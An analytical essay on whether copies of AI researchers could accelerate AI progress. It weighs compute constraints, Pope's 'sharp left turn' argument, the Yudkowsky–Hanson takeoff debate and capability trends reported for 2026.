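Tadepalli's model counts only the chips that run the AI researchers. Laboratories also need chips to test ideas, and adding researchers doesn't add chips. Suppose a human researcher spends a week planning an experiment that takes three weeks to run. A copy that plans it in an hour finishes after about three weeks instead of four, so it is only 1.33 times as fast. But choosing better experiments can partly replace running more of them. If 75 percent of the copy's experiments succeed, compared with 50 percent of the human's, it makes twice as many discoveries in the same time.

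Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far this substitution can go, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to cheaper computing by using much more of it per researcher, computing and researchers are probably good substitutes. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. Anything above 1 means growth in AI labour could keep research accelerating without more chips, if ideas don't become harder to find too quickly.

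Leading models have become much larger, so a realistic experiment now takes far more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu then accounted for this, the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

The two versions give different estimates because the prices they use moved in opposite directions. Compared with researchers' pay, computing power became much cheaper, but a single experiment on the scale of the leading models became more expensive. Both estimates also rest on poor data, with only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for computing power used in research, so they assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption affects the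 second estimate most. If research computing always rises in step with training, adjusting for training leaves little variation to link to prices, and the estimate will tend to come out near zero. The first estimate has the same missing data but doesn't depend on the number of large experiments. Neither estimate is a good reason to be confident that the supply of chips will or won't stop an acceleration.

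A more direct test would give a model and human experts the same AI research problems and compare how much computing power each used on experiments. If the model solved them with half the computing power, letting it choose the experiments would be like having twice as many chips for research.

Such a result might not hold for the largest experiments. Researchers usually test an idea on small models first, and some ideas work there but fail on large ones. The savings would also be limited, because even a perfect researcher has to run some experiments.

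### Has AI already had its great leap?

Human capabilities grew enormously over the past 100,000 years or so, although the human brain changed little. Some people expect AI capabilities to make a similar leap, which they call a "sharp left turn". In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that the human leap had a cause that can't recur in AI.

Pope writes that everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, so a species can pass on information only through slow genetic change. Humans advanced much faster once they could preserve what individuals had learned. A human brain that adjusts itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in 20 years. Pope calculates that if culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, it accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

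Pope argues that AI developers have no such waste to eliminate. The best known way to turn computing power into capabilities, he writes, is to train one large model instead of splitting the power among millions of tiny ones. Developers usually train each new model from scratch, but Pope points out that each uses far more computing power than the last. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If a company trains one model a year at that pace, all its earlier models together used a quarter as much computing power as the newest (1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 and so on). Even if the company could reuse all that work perfectly, it would gain the equivalent of no more than 25 percent extra computing power for the newest model.

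*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* objects that Pope's account of evolution is misleading because many animals also pass on information without genes, such as when young animals learn from their parents. Pope replied that these channels were already carrying about as much as they could, so they could not accumulate further capabilities. His argument allows for animal culture, but it requires human culture to be much better at accumulating capabilities, and biologists still debate how that difference arose.

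Pope accepts that AI could still improve very quickly in other ways. AI systems might do AI research or seek out new training data, for instance by running biology experiments. He expects either to cause a smaller jump than culture did. One critic replied that both closely resemble what made human culture so powerful, since people also work out how to train one another and create material to learn from. If AI could do the work of a human researcher, and many fast copies could work in parallel, the critic saw no reason why progress should not speed up by orders of magnitude.

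The critic is right that a one-time leap in human history is still some evidence about AI. If civilisation had developed smoothly over millions of years, people would reasonably expect AI to develop more smoothly too. But we can't infer the size of a jump in AI from the size of the human leap, because the human leap depended on how much learning had been wasted, and Pope shows that AI training wastes much less.

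Another critic thought that Pope had overlooked learning without outside help. Mathematicians shut in a building for a month with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics. The language models of 2023 could not keep improving their own weights in this way, so a method that let them do so might cause a leap that past progress doesn't reflect. Others replied that such a method would probably improve gradually, like most techniques in AI. Cursor's Composer, a language model, has since learned from its own work every few hours, but its gains have been modest, and engineers still decide how to score it.

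Learning by trial and error is fast only where failed attempts take little time and do little harm. *Limits to Learning* compares human culture with AI and argues that both can imitate existing knowledge quickly but need slow trial and error to go further. AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players in days because it could play as many practice games as it needed. To learn whether a drug works, a model has to wait for patients to respond. In mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, AI has moved beyond imitation very quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the share of new mathematics papers that acknowledge using AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August, and 6 percent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

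Past AI progress already includes the benefits of running one trained model on thousands of machines and of companies building on weights that others had published. Pooling what those copies learn at work would be largely new, because developers have mostly kept the copies' weights frozen. AI research is a good place to start, since a computer can record the results of software experiments and often score them.

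### Do improvements spread or stay in one place?

How much copying speeds up AI as a whole also depends on whether different developers' systems can use one another's knowledge. In *Hard Takeoff* and related posts from December 2008, Yudkowsky expected a sudden acceleration once an AI understood how to do AI research. He thought it would probably happen inside a single system, because AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. Even two AIs with the same design would form their own concepts of an apple when they first saw one, so one could not simply use the other's thoughts. AIs with different designs would usually find it easier to share the raw data and relearn everything from it.

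Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky about how long this obstacle would last. He replied that new technologies usually begin in a confusing variety of forms and then settle on common standards that make sharing easier. He also thought an AI would need a huge amount of accumulated knowledge, which a small team starting from scratch could not easily match. In a 2011 debate, he pointed out that the first places to industrialise had gained an advantage but still needed the rest of the economy, and that others could copy them.

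Hanson was right that AI would converge on a few designs. Most leading language models now use similar neural networks, so a technique that improves one often improves others. The models also depend heavily on knowledge that people had written down. But Yudkowsky was partly right about the weights. Models that companies trained separately usually store their knowledge in different ways, and averaging their weights would destroy what both had learned. Engineers can average copies that began from the same weights, an exception Yudkowsky had allowed for. Separately trained models can still learn from each other's answers, but this is much slower than copying weights.

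Secrecy also limits copying. Anyone can copy a model whose developer publishes the weights, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on a set of cybersecurity tests was six to seven months behind the best closed models. Competitors therefore catch up in months, even without the leader's weights. Exact copying speeds up progress within a company immediately, while its rivals have to rely on published research, imitation or rediscovery. If AI research accelerated sharply, a six-month lead would be worth much more than it is now.

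### What the 2026 figures show

If copies were already greatly speeding up AI research, the best models should be improving faster and faster. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capabilities. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the best score on it rose by about 8.2 points a year before early 2024 and about 15.5 points a year afterwards. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the pace since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. In November it reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best and ahead of that trend.

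The change in 2024 probably had little to do with AI doing research. Tech Jacks Solutions suggests, as an inference, that developers had begun training models to reason and were spending more on computing. The record in November could be the start of another acceleration, but one model is not enough to establish a trend. A steady rise doesn't rule out a large contribution from AI. If ideas are getting harder to find, laboratories need increasing research effort to keep the index rising at the same rate, and copies may be supplying some of that effort.

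Chips allow the number of copies to grow quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Research staff at the leading laboratories grows only about 2.4-fold a year. If copies did all the research and used a constant share of that capacity, the idea production function implies that software would improve about 1.8 times as fast as it does with human researchers, even without feedback from better software. That estimate falls between a one-time gain and an explosion, but the faster improvement would last only while capacity kept growing at that pace. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now doubles about every nine months, more slowly than in 2023.

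Researchers at OpenAI are increasing their use of coding agents much faster than this. According to Epoch AI, their usage, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. A year at that rate would multiply it by about 4,000, while OpenAI's total spending on computing is tripling each year. The doubling must slow unless agents still use only a tiny part of the company's computing power.

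Usage is also a poor measure of results. Agents may duplicate one another's work or wait for the same chips to run their experiments. If doubling the number of researchers raises the flow of ideas by 41 percent, as some studies of human research suggest, 4,000 times as many agents would produce about 63 times as many ideas.
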